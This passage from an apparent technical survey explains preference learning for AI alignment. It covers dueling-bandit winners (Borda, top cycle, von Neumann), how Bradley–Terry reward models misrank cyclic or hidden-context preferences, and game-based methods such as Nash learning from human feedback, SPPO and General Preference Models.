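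Their other algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, handles preferences that change from round to round, with regret of order (K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). It estimates scores by giving more weight to results against opponents it rarely shows, which makes the estimates noisy. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) identifies this noise as the main difficulty in estimating Borda scores when the learner sees only the winner.

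Describing options by features doesn't remove the problem. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3)T^(2/3) on Borda regret over T rounds when scores depend on d features, even if preferences never change.

### The top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. If A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, the top cycle contains A, B and C. Adding a copy of an option brings nothing into the top cycle except the copy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Ramamohan and colleagues that minimises regret against the whole top cycle. But the top cycle gives no basis for choosing among its members, and it can contain every option if one long cycle runs through them all.

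### The von Neumann winner

In a cycle, every option loses to another, but a lottery over several options need not lose to any option. A von Neumann winner is a lottery that beats each option with probability at least one half. Dudík and colleagues treat the comparisons as a game to show that every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner.

Two players each secretly choose an option, or a lottery that picks one for them. A person compares the two options. The first player's payoff is the gap of her option over the second player's, and the second player's is the negative of that. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that such a game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a lottery that guarantees her an average payoff of at least v, and the second player has one that limits the first player's average payoff to at most v.

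Since both players have the same options, v must be zero. If v were positive, the second player could copy the first player's lottery and also guarantee a positive payoff, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to zero. If v were negative, the first player could copy the second player's lottery, which leads to the same contradiction. So the first player has a lottery whose average gap over every option is at least zero, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

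For the cycle at the start of this section, let a, b and c be the probabilities of playing A, B and C. The average gap of the lottery over A is −0.2b + 0.1c, and its average gap over B is 0.2a − 0.3c. Setting both to zero gives c = 2b and a = 3b. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the lottery plays A half the time, B a sixth of the time, and C a third of the time. We can check this against each opponent:

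| Opponent | From playing A | From playing B | From playing C | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.250 | 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.050 | 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.200 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.350 | 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.083 | 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.067 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.200 | 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.133 | 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167 | 0.5 |

In a three-option cycle, the lottery picks each option with probability proportional to the gap between the other two. B beats C by the largest gap, so the lottery picks A, which beats B, most often to offset that advantage. It picks C twice as often as B, although C's Borda score is only 0.40 and B's is 0.55.

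If there is a Condorcet winner, the only von Neumann winner is the lottery that plays it every time. Adding a copy of A doesn't have to change the other options' shares, because the two copies can split A's share. Small errors in the matrix also do little harm. If every estimated entry is within 0.02 of the truth, a lottery computed from the estimates still wins at least 48% of the time against any option. The Copeland winner lacks this kind of protection, because a tiny error can change which option it is.

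The guarantee applies to the lottery, not to the option it draws. Someone who gets B from the lottery above would prefer A with probability 0.7. The lottery also gives different people different options by chance, which may be unacceptable if they expect consistent treatment. When a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner always picks it, however narrow its wins are. In the Borda example it always picks A, which 45% of people in the population described there rank last.

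### Sparring

A learner can approach a von Neumann winner by sparring, in which two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm play this game against each other. Versatile-DB uses this method.

In a simple version that Hilgendorf tested, each copy runs Exp3, an algorithm that gives every option a weight and picks options at random in proportion to their weights. When the chosen option loses, Exp3 lowers that option's weight. It lowers the weight more for options it rarely picks, to make up for how seldom they are tested.

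On the three-option cycle, if the first copy mostly plays A, the second shifts towards C, which beats A. The first copy then moves to B, which beats C, and the second moves to A, which beats B. The copies may keep moving round the cycle indefinitely, so the guarantee applies to the average of a copy's lotteries over all rounds, not to its latest lottery.

Regret here is the total average gap that the best single challenger would have had over the options shown. To bound it, suppose each copy wins at most R fewer comparisons than any fixed option would have won against the same opponents. One copy wins each round, so the two together win T times in T rounds. A fixed challenger that met every option shown would therefore win at most T + 2R of its 2T comparisons, which is only slightly more than half if R is small compared with T.

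Dudík and colleagues use an algorithm called Exp4.P for both copies and prove that, with high probability, the regret is of order √(KT log K). After on the order of K log K / ε² comparisons, the average lottery beats every option with probability at least 1/2 − ε. Hilgendorf only conjectures that the Exp3 version also approximates the von Neumann winner. Unlike Borda regret, this regret grows as √T even if preferences change, because the learner can concentrate on strong options instead of continuing to test them against weak ones.

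Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a 2016 algorithm, Sparse Sparring, that also drops options that can't belong to the lottery. The main term of its bound is of order √(sT), where s is the number of options the lottery uses. With three such options out of 100, this is about a sixth of √(KT). However, the algorithm assumes there is only one von Neumann winner, and its bound also has a term that depends on the matrix.

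When the best option depends on the query, the lottery can be over policies, which are rules that choose an option for each query. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, but the sparring algorithm must store and update a weight for each one. Dudík and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid storing these weights by using an ordinary classification program to search for good policies, but their regret grows faster, as T^(2/3).

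### How often do the rules disagree?

Dudík and colleagues constructed a matrix of five options on which the rules give very different answers:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| **B** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| **C** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| **D** | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
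| **E** | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

D is the Copeland winner, with three wins, and also the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner assigns probability one third to each of A, B and C, and none to D. It beats D with probability 0.517, mainly because A beats D so often. The top cycle contains all five options, including E, which beats only A.

Such strong disagreement seems to be rare in search data. Zoghi and colleagues drew many subsets from the 136 ranking functions and compared the winners. The von Neumann lottery included at least one Copeland winner in 99.94% of cases and every Copeland winner in 94.2%. The Borda winner was also a Copeland winner in only 51% of cases, and the lottery included the Borda winner in 78%. In over a million subsets, Dudík and colleagues never found a lottery with more than five options, and most had one or three. These figures all come from one matrix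 built with simulated clicks, so people's judgments of other material could produce much more or much less disagreement.

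## What does a reward model learn from preferences it cannot represent?

Developers who fit a reward model give each answer one score, usually without choosing between Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners. The scores produce a ranking even when people's preferences form a cycle, and that ranking can depend on which pairs people compared.

### Fitted wins match observed wins

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. A developer collects 1,000 comparisons, of which 800 are between A and B, 100 between B and C, and 100 between C and A.

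In the Bradley–Terry fit, each win pushes an option's score up by 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of that win, and each loss pushes it down by p. If an option wins w of its n comparisons with an opponent, the net force is

w(1 − p) − (n − w)p = w − np

The model's scores stop changing when each option's predicted wins, added up over all its comparisons, equal its actual wins.

C won 30 comparisons against B and 70 against A, which is half of its 200. The model expects this only if C's chances against A and B add up to 1, so C's score must lie halfway between theirs. Let x be the distance from C to each. A won 560 comparisons against B and 30 against C, so

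800σ(2x) + 100σ(x) = 590

where σ is the logistic curve. The solution is x ≈ 0.34, which gives A a score of 0.68, C 0.34 and B 0.

| Pair | Comparisons | Observed share of wins | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 800 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| A against C | 100 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| C against B | 100 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The order A, C, B contradicts two of the three majorities, while A, B, C would contradict only one. Fitting the model makes each option's predicted total wins match the data exactly, so a developer can see the error only by checking each pair separately.

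### The choice of pairs can decide the ranking

If the 800 comparisons are between B and C instead, the same calculation gives B 0.68, A 0.34 and C 0. If they are between C and A, C comes first. The ranking changes even though people's preferences are the same each time. With equal numbers of comparisons, all three options tie, but a split of 340, 330 and 330 brings back the order A, C, B, with tiny score gaps.

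*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves a general version of this. Elo, the chess rating system, adjusts two players' scores after each game by an amount proportional to the result minus the predicted probability. The scores are stable on average exactly where expected wins match actual wins, so they hover around the Bradley–Terry fit. A fixed mix of pairs has only one such set of scores if a chain of comparisons connects all the options and no result is certain. But whenever the true probabilities fail the odds test, some other mix of pairs leads to different scores.

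The proof uses mixes of comparisons with just enough pairs to connect the options. If people compare only A with B and B with C, the fit reproduces both probabilities exactly and gives A a reward 1.69 higher than C's, even though people prefer C to A 70% of the time. Leaving out a different pair gives a different ranking.

The fitted ranking can be wrong even when preferences satisfy strong transitivity. Suppose A, B, C and D run from best to worst and the better option wins 70% of the time in every pair, as with the earlier panel of experts and coin-tossers. If people compare only A with D, C with D, and B with C, the fitted scores are 0 for D, 0.85 for A and C, and 1.69 for B. A 70% win rate puts the winner 0.85 above the option it was compared with, so B ends up above A because B was compared with C, while A was compared only with D.

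### Equal comparisons give a Borda ranking

If people compare every pair equally often, the fit ranks options by Borda score, the average probability of winning against the others. To prove this, define

F(s) = sum of σ(s − s(j)) over all K options j

For an option with score s(i), this sum is its expected wins in one round of comparisons against every other option, plus one half for the term in which it meets itself. Expected wins equal actual wins, so

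F(s(i)) = (K − 1) × Borda score of i + ½

F rises with s, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

A Condorcet winner can therefore have only the second-highest fitted score. In the previous section's example, A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each, and B beats C with probability 0.95. The fitted scores are 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that A beats B with probability 0.39.

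Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, computed Elo scores for a family of such cases with three players. The first player beats each of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. They found a large region of values in which the second player ranks first, although the preferences contain no cycle. The Borda rule gives the exact boundary. The first player's win probabilities add up to 2γ and the second's to 1 − γ + δ, so the order is wrong when δ is greater than 3γ − 1. With γ at 0.55, this happens when δ exceeds 0.65. It can't happen when γ is two thirds or more.

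A reward model that fits the preferences poorly may still rank the options correctly. Under strong transitivity, if A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every other option, so A has the higher Borda score. If every pair is compared equally often, the model then reproduces the full majority order even if its fitted probabilities are wrong. Without strong transitivity, a Condorcet winner still has a Borda score above one half, and because the average over all options is one half, it can't come last.

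A developer with unbalanced data could also give each comparison between A and B less weight, so that every pair counts equally. The result would then no longer depend on how often people compared each pair, but it would still depend on which options are in the set.

### When the model supplies the options

A language model can produce too many answers for people to compare every pair equally often. Developers usually generate the answers from a model, so the answers it produces most often appear in more comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model therefore depends on the model that produced the answers.

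The proof above shows that if both answers in a pair are independent draws from the same model, the fitted reward model ranks each answer by its probability of beating another draw from that model. In the example with A, B and C, B ranks first if the model produces C more than one ninth of the time, and A ranks first otherwise. So if a developer trains the model to avoid C and then collects new comparisons, the top-ranked answer may change from B to A.

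Here the change is an improvement, since A beats B. When preferences form a cycle, new comparisons may not settle which answer is best. If a model mostly answers A, the next reward model ranks C highest, because C beats A. Once the model has learned to answer C, the reward model after that favours B, which beats C.

Voting theory normally starts from a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of learned voting rules, cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that RLHF has no such list, because the space of possible answers is vast and the model changes while people are still comparing its answers. Near-copies are a particular problem because ten versions of answer C count ten times in every other answer's average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reports a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues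 that reweighting the Bradley–Terry fit can make it robust to such copies.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns when people disagree for reasons missing from its input. They call these reasons hidden context, which can include who the annotator is, what day it is, and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the safer one. In their theory, each person picks the answer with the higher utility to them in their context, and the comparisons pool everyone's choices. They prove that when every pair of answers is compared equally often, the learned scores follow the Borda ranking of the pooled choices. The proof allows for a penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists.

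This differs from ranking answers by average utility. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from the information, while the other 20% gain 20 units each, the average gain is 3.2 units. But the answer with the information wins only 20% of comparisons against the one without it, so the reward model scores it lower.

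Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of fitting comparisons with hidden context can always recover the order of average utilities, however many comparisons it has. For example, if the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 20, everyone would still make the same choices, but the average would be a loss of 0.4 units.

Each person's utility for an answer is the average utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fit ranks answers by average utility, except under some unusual distributions. Ordinary carelessness might satisfy this condition. The grant example doesn't, because people disagree much more about the grant information than about the alternative.

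Siththaranjan and colleagues show that computing a Borda score amounts to converting each person's utilities into percentiles and averaging them. Someone who cares intensely about an answer can therefore move its score only a limited amount. That hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a small group with extreme views from dominating, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. Borda's other advantages are that A gets the higher score if everyone prefers it to B, and that people can't harm an option by ranking it higher.

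People can, however, gain by misreporting their preferences. In the previous section's population, B has a Borda score of 0.70 and A has 0.55. Half the people rank the options A, B, C. If just over 30% of the population, all from that half, claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 0.55 and A wins. To do this, they would have to coordinate and know which answers compete with their favourite.

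### A spread of scores instead of one

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another outputs probabilities for a fixed set of score values. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a draw from A's distribution exceeds a draw from B's. The spread should be wide where people disagree, and it shouldn't disappear with more data.

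They tested this on HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. In the normal version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness half, 77% after training on the harmlessness half, and only 53% after training on both. The scores therefore reflected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the model wasn't told which half each comparison came from.

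Next they used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Accuracy is the share of helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
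| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score values, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution made the problem slightly worse until each answer was also scored by the bottom 1% of its distribution. This pessimistic scoring helps because a harmful answer does very badly with the annotators who judged harmlessness. But it would not help with the grant information, which most students would still rather not see. These rates describe reward models judging prepared answers, not chatbots trained with those models.

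Giving each option a distribution of scores cannot represent every preference either. In the normal version, the option with the higher mean is always more likely to win, so cycles are impossible. In both versions, each set of draws ranks the options, and no mixture of rankings can produce a cycle in which each of three options beats the next with probability 0.7.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

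When each option has its own free score and every pair counts equally, the fit never contradicts a unanimous preference. Real reward models compute scores from features of the answers, so their fit can contradict one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They want the fit to satisfy two properties. First, if everyone prefers A to B, A should score higher (Pareto optimality). Second, if some weighted sum produces a ranking that agrees with every majority, the fit should return that ranking. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both, even if each person's own preferences follow a weighted sum and people compare every pair equally often.

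Their counterexample uses two features, say detail and warmth, and three options with values A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 0). Two thirds of people add the two features, so they rank A, B, C. The rest want as little detail as possible and ignore warmth, so they rank C, B, A. Every pair splits two to one, so the best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and C. B is halfway on detail but as warm as A, so a weighted sum can put B halfway only by giving warmth no weight.

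Now suppose each option has a near-copy. C's copy has slightly less detail than C but more warmth, and the gain in warmth is twice the loss in detail. Both groups prefer the copy, but the fitted model scores it below C because it still gives warmth almost no weight. The unanimous comparison barely affects the fit, because two nearly identical answers get nearly equal scores whatever the weights are.

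More flexible reward models don't rule this out. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the learned reward can still contradict a unanimous preference when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitable limits on its weights. Their counterexamples need more answers as the model grows, such as 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. The counterexamples also depend on carefully placed answers, so the theorems don't show how often a large reward model would make this mistake.

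The same paper offers a partial remedy for weighted sums. Under some further assumptions, the fit respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point in all directions equally often, so that no direction dominates. The fit can still disagree with a ranking that every majority supports, and a developer would find it hard to collect real answers that differ so evenly. Ge and colleagues instead designed a rule based on Copeland wins that satisfies both properties, but it replaces the usual way of fitting a reward model.

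Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles than when they are a large crowd, which rarely agrees unanimously. A reward model has clearly failed if it prefers an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz and colleagues (2025) measure the loss in utility by a training method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the model the method produces. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose A over B with probability σ(β × difference in utility), so people with a larger β choose the higher-utility option more often.

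Inconsistent choices are useful because they show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 0.1 from answer X and nothing from Y, while the other 40% get 1 from Y and nothing from X. Y has a much higher average utility, 0.4 against 0.06. With β = 10, the first group picks X only 73% of the time and the second almost always picks Y, so Y wins 56% of comparisons. With β = 100, both groups almost always pick the answer they prefer, so X wins 60%.

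For large β, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains without scores, achieves this, but RLHF's distortion is higher. If the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can be exponentially worse, or even unbounded if the options in each pair aren't independent draws from the same distribution. These are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model, as is common in practice.

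### One answer per person hides the groups

A developer might hope to find the groups in the data and treat them separately. If each person answers only one question, this can be impossible even with unlimited data. Here are three populations in which every pair splits evenly:

| Population | Kinds of people | Prefer A to B and also B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 2 | 1/2 |
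| All six rankings are equally common | 6 | 1/6 |
| Everyone tosses a coin for each answer | 1 | 1/4 |

If each person makes only one comparison, all three produce the same data. The last column differs, but to estimate it the developer needs two comparisons from the same person and a record that links them. Raheja and Pochhi, citing Qin and colleagues, report more generally that pairwise comparisons can't identify types of annotators and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models, like the one Chawla and colleagues fitted to moral dilemmas, can sometimes identify these types from pairwise comparisons, but only by assuming a form for each group's preferences.

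### Answers in proportion to their supporters

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model trained by RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the starting model always gives the first answer. If preferences shifted by two percentage points, to 49% and 51%, it would always give the second.

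The penalty softens the effect. Raheja and Pochhi give a formula in which training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e raised to the score gap divided by the penalty's weight. If the score gap is 0.04, as it is here, and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the first answer 51% of the time with a weight of 1, 60% with a weight of 0.1, and 98% with a weight of 0.01. So RLHF can be proportional in this case, but only with one weight.

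The simplest proportional rule is to pick a person at random and give their favourite answer. Pairwise data isn't enough to implement this rule, because populations with different favourites can produce the same preference matrix. In the table above, nobody in the first population ranks B first, while a third of people in the second do.

The matrix still limits the possible shares, and Kim and colleagues build their method on these limits. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to B, so A's share of first places can't exceed q(A,B). In the population with Borda scores of 0.70 for B and 0.55 for A, such limits put A's share between 50% and 55%, B's between 40% and 45%, and C's at no more than 5%. When every pair splits evenly, each share can be anywhere from zero to one half. Their method finds the shares consistent with the comparisons, then chooses a lottery over answers that is close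 to them. It also guarantees each group a minimum probability relative to its size and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. The developer can adjust a further setting to shift the lottery towards the Condorcet winner.

This notion of proportionality counts only first choices. If half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, a perfectly proportional model gives each person their least favourite answer half the time and never gives B, which nobody ranks last. Proportionality also suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. If 20% of annotators prefer a wrong answer about a drug dose, a proportional model would give that answer to one user in five.

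## Can a language model be trained without assuming a single ranking?

A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent a cycle however much data it has. A preference model avoids this by taking two answers and predicting the probability that people prefer the first. Munos and colleagues, who train language models this way, suggest starting with a language model that picks the better of two answers and then correcting it with human comparisons.

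The choice of pairs matters less for a preference model. In the previous section, a cycle with three probabilities of 0.7 gave different rankings depending on which pair people compared most. With enough comparisons of every pair, a preference model predicts 0.7 for all three, because the best prediction for a pair depends only on how people judge that pair. It may still be inaccurate on pairs that people rarely compare. A developer can also keep adding new comparisons to the same preference model during training, whereas a reward model has to be relearned when the answers change.

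### A game between two models

Munos and colleagues look for a language model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other model, because without scores a developer can't look for the model with the highest average reward. A language model picks its answers at random, so it is a lottery over answers for each prompt, and the model they want is the von Neumann winner. In this version of the two-player game, each player chooses a language model, and her payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other model's. If both players choose the von Neumann winner, neither can gain by switching, so their choices are a Nash equilibrium.

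This aim can differ from maximising reward even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Suppose three answers have strengths of 9, 2 and 1, so their scores are 2.20, 0.69 and 0. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a model can give the best answer only if it gives the worst one twice as often. Mixing those two gives an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle answer. But people prefer the middle answer to the mixture 50.5% of the time. A very high score can pull up the average, but it can't raise a win rate above 1. Without the constraint on how often the model gives each answer, both aims lead to the best answer every time.

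### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback keeps RLHF's penalty for straying from the starting model, partly because the preference model is more reliable on answers like those in its training data. Each player's payoff falls by τ times the distance between her model and the starting model, and rises by τ times the opponent's distance. This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

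(its probability under the starting model) × e^(its win rate against the equilibrium model / τ)

As in RLHF, the penalty reduces the effect of a narrow majority. In the earlier example, where 51% of people prefer the first of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often, the trained model gives the first answer 52.5% of the time with τ = 0.1 and 73% of the time with τ = 0.01.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. In the earlier cycle, A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with 0.8, and C beats A with 0.6. The von Neumann winner gives A half the time, B a sixth and C a third. If the starting model gives each answer equally often and τ is 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives A 48% of the time, B 28% and C 24%. People would prefer A to this mixture 53% of the time.

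Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which repeats three steps:

1. Mix the current model with the starting model by raising each one's probabilities to a power, multiplying them, and rescaling.
2. Calculate each answer's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the mixture by e^(η × win rate), where η is the step size, and rescale.

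In the cycle, A and B each win 53.3% of the time against a model that gives all three answers equally often, and C wins 43.3%. With η = 1, the first update raises the probabilities of A and B to 34.4% each and lowers C's to 31.1%.

In sparring, only the average of all past lotteries approaches the von Neumann winner, but storing every past version of a large language model would take too much memory. With Nash-MD, the latest model itself approaches the regularised equilibrium. After T updates, its distance from the equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates.

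The proof also requires updating the probability of every possible answer exactly, which no one can do for a language model. The practical version generates one answer from the current model and one from a mixture. If the preference model predicts that the first answer will win more than half the time, training makes that answer more likely, subject to the penalty.

Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, which gave the starting model a weight of 0.125 in the mixture, beat an RLHF model 60% of the time. A version that trained only against itself beat the RLHF model 49% of the time. One that trained only against the starting model beat the RLHF model 15% of the time, even though it beat the starting model 94% of the time. They caution that they did not set out to show that their approach is better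 than RLHF, since the two relied on different learned models whose quality may have differed.

### A simpler form of self-play

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, wanted a method that developers could run more easily on large models. Their method, SPPO, works in rounds:

1. Generate five answers to each prompt with the current model.
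2. Use a preference model to predict the result of every pair, and calculate each answer's average win rate.
3. Keep the answers that did best and worst.
4. Train the model so that the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one is close to η × (win rate − ½).
5. Repeat with new prompts.

The exact update needs a normalising constant for each prompt. SPPO replaces the logarithm of that constant with η/2, so an answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its old probability. SPPO doesn't calculate a mixture or apply a penalty tied to the original model, and step 4 is an ordinary least-squares fit.

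Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from T rounds approaches the von Neumann winner, with an error of order 1/√T, if η is also of order 1/√T. In their experiments, however, they ran three rounds, evaluated the latest model instead of the average, and set η to 1,000. At that setting, the target in step 4 makes an answer with a 60% win rate e^100 times as likely. The results therefore provide little evidence about the small, repeated steps in the theorem.

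"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" compares SPPO with repeated rounds of two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, but still assumes Bradley–Terry. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) doesn't make that assumption. All three started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used the same small preference model, PairRM. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The rates are adjusted for length because the judge tends to favour long answers. The starting model scored 17.1%.

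| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

Snorkel, a public model that others trained with three rounds of DPO, scored 26.4%. The ranking of the methods also depends on the judge. When PairRM was the judge, IPO beat SPPO in the third round. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long answers.

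### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

Reinforcement learning normally relies on rewards the learner can observe. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to use existing algorithms when people provide only comparisons.

If people's choices follow hidden scores, a program can use their comparisons to supply the algorithm with rewards. It keeps one attempt at the task as a fixed reference, along with all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the program checks whether these functions nearly agree. If they do, it returns their value. Otherwise, people compare the new attempt with the reference several times, and the program converts the new attempt's share of wins into a score gap and discards the functions that don't fit. The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would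 with real rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, not on how many attempts the algorithm makes.

This works only if the program knows the link function. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% and A to C 90.3%. Bradley–Terry scores of 0.85, 0 and −1.39 fit these figures, but so do scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 with a different link function. Now suppose a robot can either produce B for certain or take an action that leads to A 61% of the time and C 39% of the time. The Bradley–Terry scores favour B, and the other scores favour the gamble. More comparisons of A, B and C can't settle which is right. (Wang and colleagues' proof has the two chances the wrong way round, and with those numbers both sets of scores favour B.)

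The number of comparisons also grows with the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope, so saturation can make it enormous.

If no scores fit the comparisons, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner using a form of sparring. Each player has a separate copy of the task, and a person compares the results. When the person judges only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, each player can run an existing algorithm for rewards chosen by an adversary. With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons to come within ε of a von Neumann winner, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound has no slope factor because ε measures error in win probabilities rather than scores.

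Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be more difficult than standard reinforcement learning. When preferences come from hidden scores, this depends on a known link function with a reasonable slope. For general preferences, which need not come from such scores, they leave open whether single-player reinforcement learning is enough, so a developer may have to train the model against an opponent that keeps changing.

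### Representing a cycle with a few numbers

A preference model that reads two answers together has to run 4,950 times to compare 100 answers with one another, and its prediction can change if the answers swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It reads each answer once and gives it a short list of numbers, and a simple formula then compares the lists. If each answer has two numbers, a and b, the log-odds that A beats B are

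a(A) × b(B) − b(A) × a(B)

Swapping A and B changes only the formula's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a(A) − a(B), the score difference used in the Bradley–Terry model.

Two numbers per answer are enough for the cycle above:

| Answer | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.85 |
| C | −1.64 | −0.41 |

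The formula gives log-odds of 0.85 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, or probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. On a graph, the three answers lie around the origin, and each beats the next anticlockwise. For larger sets of answers, the model applies the same formula to several pairs of numbers and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2K numbers per answer can represent any set of log-odds among K answers. Their experiments used between two and eight numbers per answer.

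The version they trained is more restricted because it scales every answer's list to length 1. With two numbers per list, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds between two answers are proportional to the sine of the angle between their points. This version can only approximate Bradley–Terry, because the sine of the sum of two angles is less than the sum of their sines. It can't represent the cycle in the table exactly either, since the three log-odds would have to form the sides of a triangle, and 1.39 is more than 0.85 + 0.41. Adding a second pair of numbers solves both problems, because the extra pair can bring each list to length 1 without changing the log-odds.

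Another approach is to keep an ordinary score for each answer and add a separate cyclic part. Balduzzi and others made this kind of split in 2018 work on games, which Zhang and colleagues mention. In the example, the log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.64, so the cyclic part contributes 0.88, a third of the total, to each link. Scores of 0.15 for A, 0.18 for B and −0.33 for C account for the rest. A developer can then see how much of the preference is cyclic and penalise that part so that the model uses it only when the data clearly require it.

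The extra flexibility requires more data because there are more weights to learn. If ten fixed features describe each answer, an ordinary linear score has ten weights. A cyclic part built from the same features adds another 45, one for each pair of features.

### Do the gains come from representing cycles?

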